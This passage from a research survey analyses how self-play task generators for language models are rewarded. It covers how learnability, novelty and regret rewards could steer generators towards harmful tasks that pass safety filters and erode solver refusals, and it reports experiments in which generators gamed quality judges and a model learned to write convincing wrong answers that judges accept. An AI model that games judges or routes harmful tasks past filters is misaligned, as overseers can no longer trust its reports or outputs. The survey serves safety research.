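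Some novelty searches also reach valid designs by starting from invalid ones. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a program that evolves spaceship designs and keeps those that break a constraint in a separate population. There, it breeds from the designs closest to meeting the constraints, and any offspring that meet them all join the main population. A task generator that repaired its rejected tasks this way would probably produce many that only just passed the filter.

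### Gaming the novelty score

A generator can also raise its novelty score without producing anything substantively new. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that hand-written measures of novelty and interestingness are generally open to this Goodhart effect. The result can be many solutions that look different but are all trivial. Rewarding learning progress has a similar weakness, because an agent could keep learning forever to arrange silverware in slightly new ways.

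They instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, reasoning that it has absorbed human ideas of interest from human writing. OMNI-EPIC later adopted this approach. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, by mixing 15 interesting tasks with 90 numerical variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. When the language model judged a task boring, the system cut its sampling weight to a thousandth. The agent learned more than it did with uniform sampling or with learning progress alone. However, the tasks came from a fixed list, so no generator could learn to produce tasks that the judge would rate as interesting.

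Later work gives this idea partial support. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems contributors to Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, had marked as main results. The best single feature reported, the depth of the earlier results that a theorem builds on, ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in about 73% of pairs. A language-model judge that saw only the statement reached 76%, a combination of measurable features 78%, and the judge and features together 81%. Single formulas fall short, as Zhang and colleagues say, but several simple features together can match a judge. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, raise a different objection, that the tasks a person would want to learn next may not be the ones that help an AI system improve.

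A novelty score that rewards superficial changes, such as renamed variables or unusual wording, may be less dangerous for a safety filter than a better score, because the generator can earn the reward without changing the task itself. A better score removes that easy reward, so more of the optimization goes into real differences between tasks, including differences in hazard. *OpenSIR* (2025) shows how much a diversity reward can broaden a generator's output. Its mathematics problems clustered in a few narrow areas until the reward was added, then covered nearly twice as many concepts and reached areas outside two standard training sets.

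*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) measures novelty by the situations the solver encounters and the actions it takes, so rewording a task would not make it more novel. But if a solver has always acted safely, a task that led it into an unsafe situation would count as new, because the solver has no experience of such situations.

### Learnability and the half-willing solver

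Learnability depends on the solver's success rate, and a refusal normally counts as a failure. Suppose the coding model produces working code for a harmful task 95% of the time when it doesn't refuse. If it never refuses, its success rate $p$ is 0.95 and the learnability score $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475. If it refuses 45% of the time, $p$ falls to about 0.52 and the score rises to about 0.25, the maximum. The generator's reward for the task is then about five times as large, even though the model is no less skilled.

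More generally, let $s$ be the success rate when the solver tries and $d$ the share of attempts it declines, so that $p = s(1-d)$. Declining some attempts raises the score if $s(2-d) > 1$. When $s$ is 0.95, this holds for any refusal rate up to about 95%. When $s$ is below 0.5, refusals always lower the score. The effect therefore favours harmful tasks that the solver usually completes when it tries but declines about half the time.

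*CompassPlay* (2026) notes that Absolute Zero's reward, based on one minus the success rate, is also common. The table gives both scores for the harmful task, with the second averaged over the possible results of eight attempts.

| Share of attempts declined | Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | One minus success rate, or zero if all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
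| 45% | 52% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 73% | 26% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second reward favours tasks that the solver declines more often, and it peaks at a refusal rate of about 73%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows that, under either type of reward, the generator has a single best solver success rate to aim for. With eight attempts per task, the reward in that system peaks at a success rate of about 20%. A solver that succeeds on 95% of the attempts it doesn't decline would have that success rate if it declined 79% of attempts.

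The solver earns reward only for working code, so when some of its eight attempts succeed and others are refusals, training makes refusals less likely. As the solver stops refusing the task, its success rate returns to 95% and the learnability score to 0.0475. The generator then earns more from another task that the solver sometimes refuses. Tasks that the solver always refuses score zero at first. But if the drop in refusals carries over to them, the solver may start attempting them occasionally, and they will begin to earn reward too.

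This argument depends on solvers answering the same prompt inconsistently, and there is evidence that they do. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with varying random seeds and amounts of randomness in sampling. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one type of answer (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Some of this variation came from the language model that classified the answers.

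The models wavered mostly on ambiguous requests. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, 89% of requests for copyrighted material got unstable answers, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of those about self-harm. Prompts with openly harmful words such as "bomb" got slightly steadier answers. If ambiguity affects a filter in the same way, the tasks that make the solver waver will often be close to the filter boundary. Openly harmful tasks would earn the generator little reward, because the filter would block most of them and the solver would decline the rest. Larsen tested single prompts on fairly small models and did no training, so the study doesn't show that a generator would find such tasks.

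Rewarding only correct answers can remove refusals that aren't about safety. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition problems. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models said "I don't know" at most 16% of the time, and usually about 1% or less. Some had declined far more often before training. In a second run, 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and the models were also rewarded for declining those. Three of the four then declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The smallest model improved much less. Safety refusals may be harder to train away than these admissions of ignorance.

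Rewarding refusals can also make a solver refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a search agent trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for refusing refused 99.9% of questions. Almost every task would have a learnability near zero for such a solver, so it would avoid learning from harmful tasks but would also learn almost nothing from harmless ones.

A middling success rate can also have causes other than skill or refusal. The self-play software paper argues that a capable generator could reach its target rate with a test that passes at random. If the rules forbid randomness, the test could compute a random-looking result from the text of the solver's code. The generator could also vary one narrow measure of difficulty, such as the length of a multiplication problem. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that a generator could similarly adjust how often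 the solver declines a request by making it sound more or less suspicious. Random tests would waste training without putting pressure on the safety filter, whereas suspicious wording would bring tasks closer to the filter's threshold.

Low success rates are also a sign of broken tasks. When *OpenSIR* lowered the minimum success rate for accepted problems from 0.5 to 0.1, more invalid problems entered training, and the solver's average score fell from 29.57 to 25.97.

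### Regret that a safe solver cannot remove

Suppose a task asks the coding model to make a slow program faster, and the return depends on speed. The best safe rewrite earns 0.7, but deleting the program's security checks makes it faster still and earns 1.0, the best achievable return. A solver that always keeps the checks therefore has a regret of at least 0.3, however skilled it becomes.

Early in training, other tasks will have higher regret. Once the solver has learned enough to bring their regret below 0.3, the generator gets the most reward by proposing the speed task repeatedly. The filter may pass this task because a request to speed up a program looks harmless. The danger is in one way of doing it, so a filter that reads only the request could give it a score of 0.05. Rewarding regret can therefore lead the generator to propose unsafe tasks that the filter passes with scores far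 from its boundary.

If the solver keeps the security checks, the curriculum stalls on a task from which the solver has nothing more to learn. If the solver learns to delete them, its regret falls to zero and the generator moves on to other tasks. Training pushes towards the second outcome, because the solver earns 1.0 for deleting the checks and 0.7 for keeping them.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) proved that such stalls can happen and produced them in experiments, though with a different cause. In its main example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal in opposite arms. The agent earns 1 for choosing the right arm and −1 for the wrong one. It can do no better than guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1.0 on each maze. The paper calls this regret *irreducible*. Ordinary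 mazes in the same example have a regret of at most 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret therefore ends up proposing only the two T-mazes, even if the agent still has much to learn from the ordinary ones.

The proof concerns the equilibrium between generator and solver, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour. The solver's worst-case regret is as low as possible there. But the generator no longer proposes levels with lower regret, so nothing makes the solver improve on them.

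The experiments used exact regret to select levels. In the maze experiment, the agent trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did badly on ordinary mazes. In another game, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. In some rounds it could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for ten times the reward. Selecting by regret gave the agent almost only guessing rounds, and it then failed even when it could see the answer. A simulated running robot had a return of −19 after training on levels selected by regret, compared with 321 after training with the researchers' own method, ReMiDi.

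ReMiDi first trains the solver on the levels with the highest regret. It then fixes the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, stops the generator from choosing those levels or any indistinguishable from them, and repeats the process with the rest. Beukman and colleagues proved that this keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels.

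On the speed task, ReMiDi would end the stall if the solver had kept the security checks throughout the first stage. If the solver had learned to delete them, ReMiDi would lock that behaviour in. The T-maze agent can do no better than guess, but the coding model can raise its return at any time by acting unsafely, which is a problem ReMiDi was not designed for.

A different definition of regret would remove the incentive. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a theoretical paper on safe reinforcement learning, compares the learner with the best *safe* policy and counts safety violations separately. By this definition, a solver that earns 0.7 with the checks in place has a regret of zero. But this works only if the safety measure counts the deletion as a violation. If it doesn't, the best "safe" return is 1.0 and the regret is 0.3 again.

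### What regret estimates miss

Poor estimates of regret may have hidden this problem so far. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the two common estimates track success rate rather than regret, because both rely on the solver's poor predictions of its own return. When they could measure regret, as one minus the success rate on levels known to be solvable, they trained agents about as robust as those from their own learnability method. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same score selected those levels and training went badly.

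The speed task is an example of what the estimates would not capture. Suppose the solver always keeps the security checks, earns 0.7 and correctly predicts that it will.

- *Positive value loss* averages how far the solver does better than it predicted. Here it never does, so the estimate is about zero.
- *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the solver has ever had on the task. This is also zero at first. If the solver deletes the checks even once, the highest return becomes 1.0, and the estimate stays near 0.3 for as long as the solver goes on predicting 0.7.
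- The newer estimate from Mead and colleagues compares what the solver got with the best return that its own predictions suggested during the attempt. This too is about zero for a consistently safe solver. If the solver sometimes deletes the checks, its prediction rises above 0.7, and every attempt in which it keeps them looks like underperformance.

All three would therefore miss an unsafe shortcut that the solver never takes, even though true regret would be 0.3 throughout. The last two begin to favour the task once the solver has taken the shortcut. With these estimates, a regret-based generator would behave rather like a learnability-based one, since both would favour tasks on which the solver already sometimes takes unsafe shortcuts.

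Researchers are developing better estimates of regret. Mead and colleagues tested theirs in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the goal and the agent must first fetch a key. Random mazes rarely have a blocked goal, and level replay with the two older estimates did very badly. Replay with the new estimate did much better and also beat sampling by learnability. *TRACED* (2025) adds the solver's error in predicting what will happen next, and proves that with the right weighting this gives a tighter bound on the estimate's error. Training a separate best policy for each task would be more direct, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the extra training limits how many tasks a system can score.

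*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that regret estimates can also overemphasize tasks on which the agent does badly only because of randomness. Beukman and colleagues built their experiments to contain irreducible regret. They acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because the estimates were imperfect, but expect it to matter more as estimates improve.

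### Which reward presses hardest?

The three rewards differ most clearly on a harmful task that the solver always declines. Suppose the task passes the filter by mistake and a willing solver would complete it every time. Its novelty is high at first and falls as similar tasks enter the archive. Its learnability is zero. Its true regret is 1.0, the highest possible in a pass-or-fail task, and stays there as long as the solver refuses.

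Accurately measured regret should therefore put the most pressure on the filter, and the pressure does not fade while the solver remains safe. This holds only if regret is measured against a policy that is free to act unsafely. In PAIRED, that would depend on the antagonist. An antagonist trained only for return would probably complete the harmful task, and the generator would be rewarded for finding more like it. An antagonist with the same refusals as the solver would also fail, so regret would be zero. Because the generator favors high-regret tasks, designers can also use it to find and correct a solver's weaknesses.

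In current language-model systems, learnability and similar rewards are probably the greater concern. The system can compute them by counting successes, without estimating the best possible return. The pressure on the filter is strongest when the solver is skilled, refuses inconsistently and earns nothing for declining. It disappears if the solver always declines harmful tasks. A system could also reduce it by leaving refusals out of the success rate. The harmful task that the solver declines 45% of the time would then score 0.0475 instead of 0.25.

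Rewarding novelty probably puts the least pressure on the filter on average, since most new tasks have nothing to do with hazards. But firm refusals by the solver do not reduce this pressure, because novelty is scored against the archive. The pressure grows as the archive fills the permitted region, and it is greatest when the filter has a blind spot and the novelty score captures real differences between tasks. Many systems combine rewards, and a generator rewarded for both novelty and learnability would do best with tasks that are unlike any the filter has let through before and that the solver refuses about half the time.

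## What do generators do to validity and quality filters in practice?

The best measurements of trained task generators come from filters that check whether tasks are valid or useful, not whether they are safe. In several systems, the generator learned an easy way to earn its reward. One added needless alternatives to its theorems, another wrote questions with several right answers, and a third copied theorems from its prompt and renamed the variables. As a result, the solver lost anywhere from a little to nearly all of the benefit of training. Still, in three of the systems, continuing to train the generator produced a better solver than freezing it.

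### Theorems that are hard for no good reason

The most detailed experiment is in formal mathematics. Formal theorems are written in a language such as Lean, whose compiler checks every step of a proof, so a solver cannot earn reward with a wrong proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. Three copies of one 7-billion-parameter model act as generator, solver and quality judge. In each round, the generator writes one simpler, related theorem for every target the solver has not yet proved. The solver then attempts each target and each new theorem eight times. Training updates the generator and the solver, while the judge stays fixed.

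The generator's reward for a theorem is a product of two terms:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{judge}}.$$

The first term is one minus the solver's success rate. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the round. For the second term, the judge rates the theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1):

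$$R_{\text{judge}} = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}).$$

If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero. A directly useful theorem with one clear conclusion scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, but the same theorem with several unrelated "or" clauses in its conclusion scores zero. The generator gets no reward for a theorem that scores zero, but the solver can still train on it.

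Bailey and colleagues then removed the judge and rewarded the generator for the first term alone. The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets' conclusions. The solver proved many of these theorems and the compiler accepted the proofs, so they were valid tasks. Without the judge, the generator supplied far more provable theorems, but the solver proved fewer targets.

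Adding "or" clauses probably increased the generator's reward because they lower the solver's success rate without adding any mathematics. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so the solver has to work out which part it can prove. More clauses make this search longer, so the solver fails more often but not always, which the first term rewards.

The loss to the solver was small compared with the change in the theorems. From the training curves, the researchers estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the judge and 65.5% without it. These estimates are uncertain. Refitting the main run's curve to random halves of its data gave a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the estimate by 1.6 points. The 1.6-point gap between the versions would be weak evidence alone, but the version with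 the judge was also ahead at every point in training. Both versions did much better than training the solver on the targets alone. With the judge, the small model eventually proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved in four attempts at each.

A version with a frozen generator, which could not learn to exploit any reward, helps to explain the small loss. It did better than training on the targets alone but worse than training the generator without a judge. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen generator produced, and the supply of useful ones shrank. The generator trained without a judge came to write mostly bloated theorems, but over the whole run it still helped the solver more than the frozen one did. Some of that advantage may have come before the theorems deteriorated, which happened after about four million model outputs.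 The main run lasted for about eight million.

In the other version, the generator had no judge and was given no targets. It wrote many theorems that were hard but provable, but the solver did no better than with the targets alone. Showing the generator a target therefore seems to be much of what kept its theorems useful, even when the reward didn't require them to be relevant.

Bailey and colleagues say they noticed the deterioration only because they trained for longer than researchers had in earlier work. A system that looks healthy in a shorter study may just not have reached this stage.

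The generator's ability to find such theorems also depended on the solver. When the researchers trained the solver with a different algorithm, CISPO, its attempts at each theorem soon became nearly identical. Success rates clustered at 0% and 100%, both of which give the generator no reward, so the generator stopped learning. This supports the earlier argument that a reward based on success rates puts pressure on a filter only while the solver's results vary.

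### Did the judge resist the generator?

The average score from the judge, a small model that was not trained during the run, stayed high throughout while the first term of the reward rose. The share of "or" conclusions and their average length stayed close to those of the targets. This is evidence against the idea that a trained generator will always learn to exploit a fixed judge.

However, the researchers had prepared the judge for this generator. They ran a long test, read the theorems it produced and rewrote the judge's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The final rubric gives zero to a conclusion with several unrelated "or" clauses, the flaw that dominated when they removed the judge. The low share of "or" conclusions therefore shows that the judge could enforce a rule against a known flaw. It is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody had noticed, since the judge would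 give theorems with those flaws high scores too.

The score also gave the generator an incentive to approach the limit. Suppose the judge gives a clear theorem a 7 and the solver fails to prove it on half its attempts. The reward is 7 × 0.5, or 3.5. If the generator adds closely related alternatives, which the rubric rates as complexity 2, the judge's score falls to 5. But if the solver now fails on seven of eight attempts, the reward rises to 5 × 0.875, or about 4.4. The generator would gain from the extra clauses as long as the judge considered them related. The measurements suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, perhaps because each step towards the limit lowers the score by a point, a penalty that a plain pass-or-fail filter doesn't have.

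The number of targets proved is better evidence that the judge helped, because that number was not part of the generator's reward. Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets the solver proved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems written for that target were suitable for training, as one would expect if those theorems were useful steps towards the target. But the solver was also improving over time, so it might have found theorems written for any target easier. The researchers expect that a fixed judge will not be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a theorem useful will change as the solver improves.

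### Questions with more than one right answer

In the theorem experiment, the "or" conclusions spread when no filter checked for quality. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that got past a filter meant to stop them. The system trains a model to answer questions using a search engine. The generator receives an answer, such as the name of a singer, searches for related documents and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The same model then acts as the solver and searches for the answer without being shown those documents.

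The generator's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, even for questions the solver never gets right, so a question with a wrong reference answer would earn the maximum. To prevent this, the system gives the solver the documents the generator found and asks it to answer from them without searching. If the solver cannot, the system rejects the question. Simple rules also reject questions that are very short, contain the answer or were written without a search.

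The check confirms that the documents support the expected answer, but not that it is the only right one. In one case, the generator had to write a question whose answer was Otis Williams, a founder of the Motown group The Temptations, and it wrote only "Temptations singer". The documents were mostly about Williams, so a solver reading them could give the expected name. A solver searching freely found several members of the group, and in one published attempt it answered David Ruffin, which the system marked wrong. Similarly, a generator that had read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which makes little sense to a solver that doesn't know which five people are meant.

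The reward favours these false passes. The generator earns 0.8 if the solver gives the expected name in one of five attempts at an ambiguous question, but only 0.2 if the solver answers a clear question correctly in four of five. Lu and colleagues responded by mixing unrelated documents from other questions into the check. The generator has no information about which documents the system will add, so a question that works only with its own small set of documents is more likely to fail the check.

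They compared several versions using a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks of simpler questions and four of questions that require combining several facts.

| Version | Simpler questions | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Trained without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
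| Check with 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training achieved almost nothing without the check, which is the clearest sign in these studies that a generator's faulty tasks can cancel the benefit of a curriculum. The check accounts for most of the improvement on simpler questions, even though ambiguous questions could get through it. The benefit of the unrelated documents is less certain. Scores on the harder questions fall, rise and fall again as the number of documents increases, and each benchmark has at most 500 questions, so part of the gain at four documents may be chance.

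The share of questions that passed the check rose from near zero to about 50% over training. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator learned to write better questions, but the share could also have risen because it learned which ambiguous questions pass. The large benchmark gains make it unlikely that most passing questions were faulty, though a better test would be to count the right answers to each question in a sample. The researchers had another language model rate the questions, and its difficulty ratings rose over training, but those ratings do not measure whether a question has a single right answer.

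The system normally gives a rejected question zero reward. With a penalty of −0.1 instead, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The penalty made the generator's outputs more random, which led to more rejections and more penalties. The solver's reward still rose because the solver was training repeatedly on a stock of old questions, so on its own that reward would have wrongly suggested that training was going well.

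### Penalties for bad questions about documents

Other systems penalize invalid questions without such a collapse. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen et al., 2025) trains a model to reason over long documents. The generator writes a question and reference answer from some of the documents, the solver answers from a larger set, and the same model judges whether the two answers have the same meaning. The generator loses 1 point for a malformed question and 0.5 for one that the solver can answer without the documents. The second penalty targets questions that test the model's existing knowledge or have little to do with the text.

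For valid questions, the reward follows a bell curve centered on a solver success rate of 50%. Success on four of eight attempts earns the maximum of 1, two or six earns about 0.32, and none or all earns zero. Yang and colleagues argue that this also discourages wrong reference answers, because the solver will usually match a wrong answer on almost none of its attempts, or on almost all of them if it shares the mistake, and the reward is low in both cases. But if the solver makes the same mistake on half its attempts, the faulty question earns the full reward.

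In their ablations on a 7-billion-parameter model, the filters seemed to help modestly. The full system raised the average score from 38.2 to 47.2. Without the filter for questions that need no documents, the score was 46.2, and without the penalty for malformed questions it was 46.1. But removing the first filter improved results on financial reports by 1.2 points. Freezing the generator hurt much more, lowering the average to 42.6. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in their search system, which averaged 49.5 with the full method and 44.2 when only the solver trained.

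Yang and colleagues also measured question difficulty by having a separate, larger model attempt the questions. Difficulty rose during normal training and stayed flat when they froze the generator. Because the larger model was outside the training loop, the generator could not raise this measure just by exploiting quirks of its own solver. But the measure counts every failed attempt as difficulty, so questions with wrong reference answers would also raise it.

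Differences in training methods may explain why penalties had different results. Yang and colleagues subtract the average reward of a batch before each update, so each question's reward counts relative to the others. Lu and colleagues updated their generator after a single question per prompt, without this comparison. A negative reward made that question less likely but gave the generator no information about what to write instead. Neither team tested this explanation.

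### When the model supplies its own answers

The source of a generator's reference answers determines which errors a filter can catch. R-Zero invents problems without any outside data and takes the solver's most common answer as correct. Its generator earns $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, according to *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Because the majority answer counts as correct, $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the majority. The reward is therefore highest when only half the attempts agree, and the majority answer is likely to be less reliable then than when nearly all agree. As the generator improves at earning its reward, more of the reference answers could be wrong.

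Li and colleagues warn that purely self-generated training can drift in this way as errors compound. In their system, the generator instead writes questions and answers from retrieved web pages. A rule-based check rejects answers that a program cannot verify and gives the generator a penalty of 0.1. When the model proposes a new topic, the system searches Wikipedia and normally accepts the topic only if its name closely matches an article title. This should stop invented topics, but it compares only names.

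Li and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 33.3 to 43.1 with their system and to 40.6 with R-Zero. Their system's higher score fits their concern about drift, but the two systems also differ in their training data, algorithms and number of attempts per question. In a separate test, stricter cleaning of the web pages added between 0.5 and 1.7 points. That filter works on text written by people who are not responding to the generator's reward, so the result does not show how well a filter works against a trained generator.

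### Copies that count as new theorems

*CompassPlay* uses the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, but its generator creates each new theorem from one that the solver has already proved, called the seed. The system calculates how training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver's weights, and how training on the seed's proof would change them. The more closely the directions of the two changes match, the higher the generator's reward. This is meant to favour theorems that build the same skills as the seed.

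The generator can match a seed theorem most easily by repeating it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds, measured by shared words and symbols. In an otherwise identical system, a generator rewarded only for difficulty produced less than 1% near-copies from the 40th round on. Apart from differences in variable names, theorem names and spacing, 77.5% of the theorems in the 39th round were identical to their seeds, and the compiler accepted the proofs of all these copies.

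To stop this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, which is one minus the share of words and symbols in common with the seed. Near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from the 60th round to the 150th. The comparison that ignores names, which the reward did not use, gives no sign that the generator evaded this factor by changing just enough symbols to make copies look new. At the 40th round, it classed more theorems as near-copies than the raw measure did (4.5% compared with 1.5%). But it also found more in the run rewarded only for difficulty (2.5% compared with 0.5%), where the generator had no reason to disguise copies.

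The copying did surprisingly little damage. Between the 15th and 115th rounds, the copying generator's solver had proved an average of 3.1 more targets than the solver trained with the difficulty reward. With the novelty factor, the solver was ahead by 13.6 targets, and with novelty as the only reward, it was behind by 7.9. These differences are small for runs that each proved about 2,000 targets, and the researchers ran each version once. Still, the novelty-only result suggests that making theorems look different from their seeds is not useful in itself.

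Copying occurred only when the generator was rewarded for resembling the seed and the solver could prove the seed. Bailey and colleagues' generator was given only unproved targets, so the solver would usually fail on an exact copy and the generator would get no reward. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, the reference problems never appeared in the generator's prompt, so the generator could not copy them.

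### Which patterns recur?

Rewards based on success rates do not distinguish a hard task from a confusing one. A theorem with needless clauses and a question with three right answers both lower the solver's success rate, and both are probably easier to write than a task that requires a new skill. Even if a task earns zero reward when every attempt fails, faulty tasks that the solver sometimes solves still earn a reward, and the generator can learn to produce more of them.

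In the theorem, search and copying experiments, researchers inspected the generated tasks, identified a flaw and added a penalty or a harder check for it. The two theorem systems then produced far fewer tasks with the flaw. This is encouraging for developers who inspect their generator's output, but we don't know how many flaws the inspections missed. In each experiment, researchers could also use the number of targets proved or benchmark scores to tell whether the repair had worked. Those measures would be a poor guide to whether a repair to a safety filter had worked, because training on well-written malware tasks could raise them.

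Freezing the generator would prevent it from learning such tricks, but it produced a worse solver in experiments by Bailey, Lu, Yang and their colleagues. Developers who want the strongest solver therefore have a reason to keep training the generator, which maintains the optimization pressure on whatever filter they use.

These experiments support some parts of the argument about filter pressure better than others. They show that training can move a generator towards tasks that meet every formal requirement but are worth little. Lu and colleagues also give examples of faulty tasks that pass a filter and that the reward favours, but they do not say how common such tasks were. None of the studies measured whether tasks gathered just inside a filter's threshold. Most of their filters give only a yes or no. Bailey and colleagues' judge did give a score, and the average stayed high rather than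 sinking towards the cutoff.

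## Can a generator learn to produce what a filter wrongly accepts?

In experiments on mathematics and coding problems, language models learned to write wrong answers that a judge accepts, and requiring several judges to agree gave only partial protection. No known published study has trained a task generator whose output passes through a safety filter and measured whether more unsafe tasks get through, though the closest test found few unsafe tasks.

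### A judge without an answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. Each model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then judged its own answers. It saw the problem, the final number and a short explanation, but no reference solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to make accepted answers more likely. Most runs went through this cycle twice.

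On a separate set of test problems, Zhou also compared each final answer with the correct number, but did not give the result to the judge or use it in the reward. This comparison was an *audit check*, a second check used only to measure the errors of the first.

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 1,319 test problems. Training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, but true accuracy stayed near 0.20, so most of the answers the judge accepted after training were wrong.

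The pass rate $P$ has two parts, one from right answers and one from wrong ones:

$$P = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In one of the three runs, $f$ rose from 0.65 to 0.91 during training. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after. Right answers therefore contributed about 0.20 to the pass rate throughout, while the contribution from wrong answers grew from 0.52 to 0.72.

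Subtracting accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$P - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a.$$

Arithmetic limits the gap to the share of wrong answers, whichever judge is used. The experiment shows how close training can come to that limit. With an initial accuracy of 0.21, the limit was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74.

Because one model played both roles, training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. Zhou tested this by keeping the original judge fixed and showing it wrong answers from before and after training. The judge's false-pass rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a sample of 128 problems, so the answers themselves had changed. The accepted wrong answers from after training were tidily laid out and, on average, shorter than the earlier ones.

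A control run suggests that the judge's reward caused the change. Zhou kept the same data and training algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the correct number. The gap then moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. That small gain suggests that this training could teach the model very little mathematics, so making errors more convincing was the easier way to earn the judge's reward.

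### How much depended on low accuracy?

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at an accuracy of 0.84, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, but there were few of them. On factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the true rate.

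A coding experiment shows that a large gap can also appear when the model is free to reason. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the system submitted one that the model itself judged correct. Hidden unit tests served as the audit check. The gap grew from 0.20 with a single program to choose from to 0.59 with 16, while the share of submitted programs that passed the tests hardly changed (0.27 and 0.29). No training took place, so selection alone widened the gap, as in the earlier worked example of choosing among accepted tasks.

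When Zhou repeated the full experiment with a model from Google's Gemma family, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. In those three, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-pass rate rose.

A model with room for real improvement may improve before it learns to exploit the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of school problems and let it write out its reasoning. The reward was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a reward based on the true answers. When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, so an experiment that stopped at the peak would have counted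 as a success for the judge.

### Why did three judges do little better than one?

A natural defence is to accept an answer only if several judges agree. Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three families, made by different companies. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run. The last row is the product of the three rates, which is the share that all three would accept if their errors were independent.

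| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (gave the reward) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| All three agree | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

The average for unanimous acceptance after training was 65% over three runs, so the 55% in the table is a cautious figure.

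Zhou argues that the judges share a blind spot. Without a reference solution, each relies on how plausible an answer looks, and the same answers look plausible to all three. Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers look odd, and each judge accepts 10% of those, while the other half look right, and each judge accepts 80%. Each judge then accepts 45% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept about 9%. Because they tend to accept the same answers, all three would instead accept about 26%, nearly all from the half that look right. If training then made every wrong answer look right, the figure would rise to 51%. Zhou proves that under this model no voting rule can reject the most plausible errors, as long as an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

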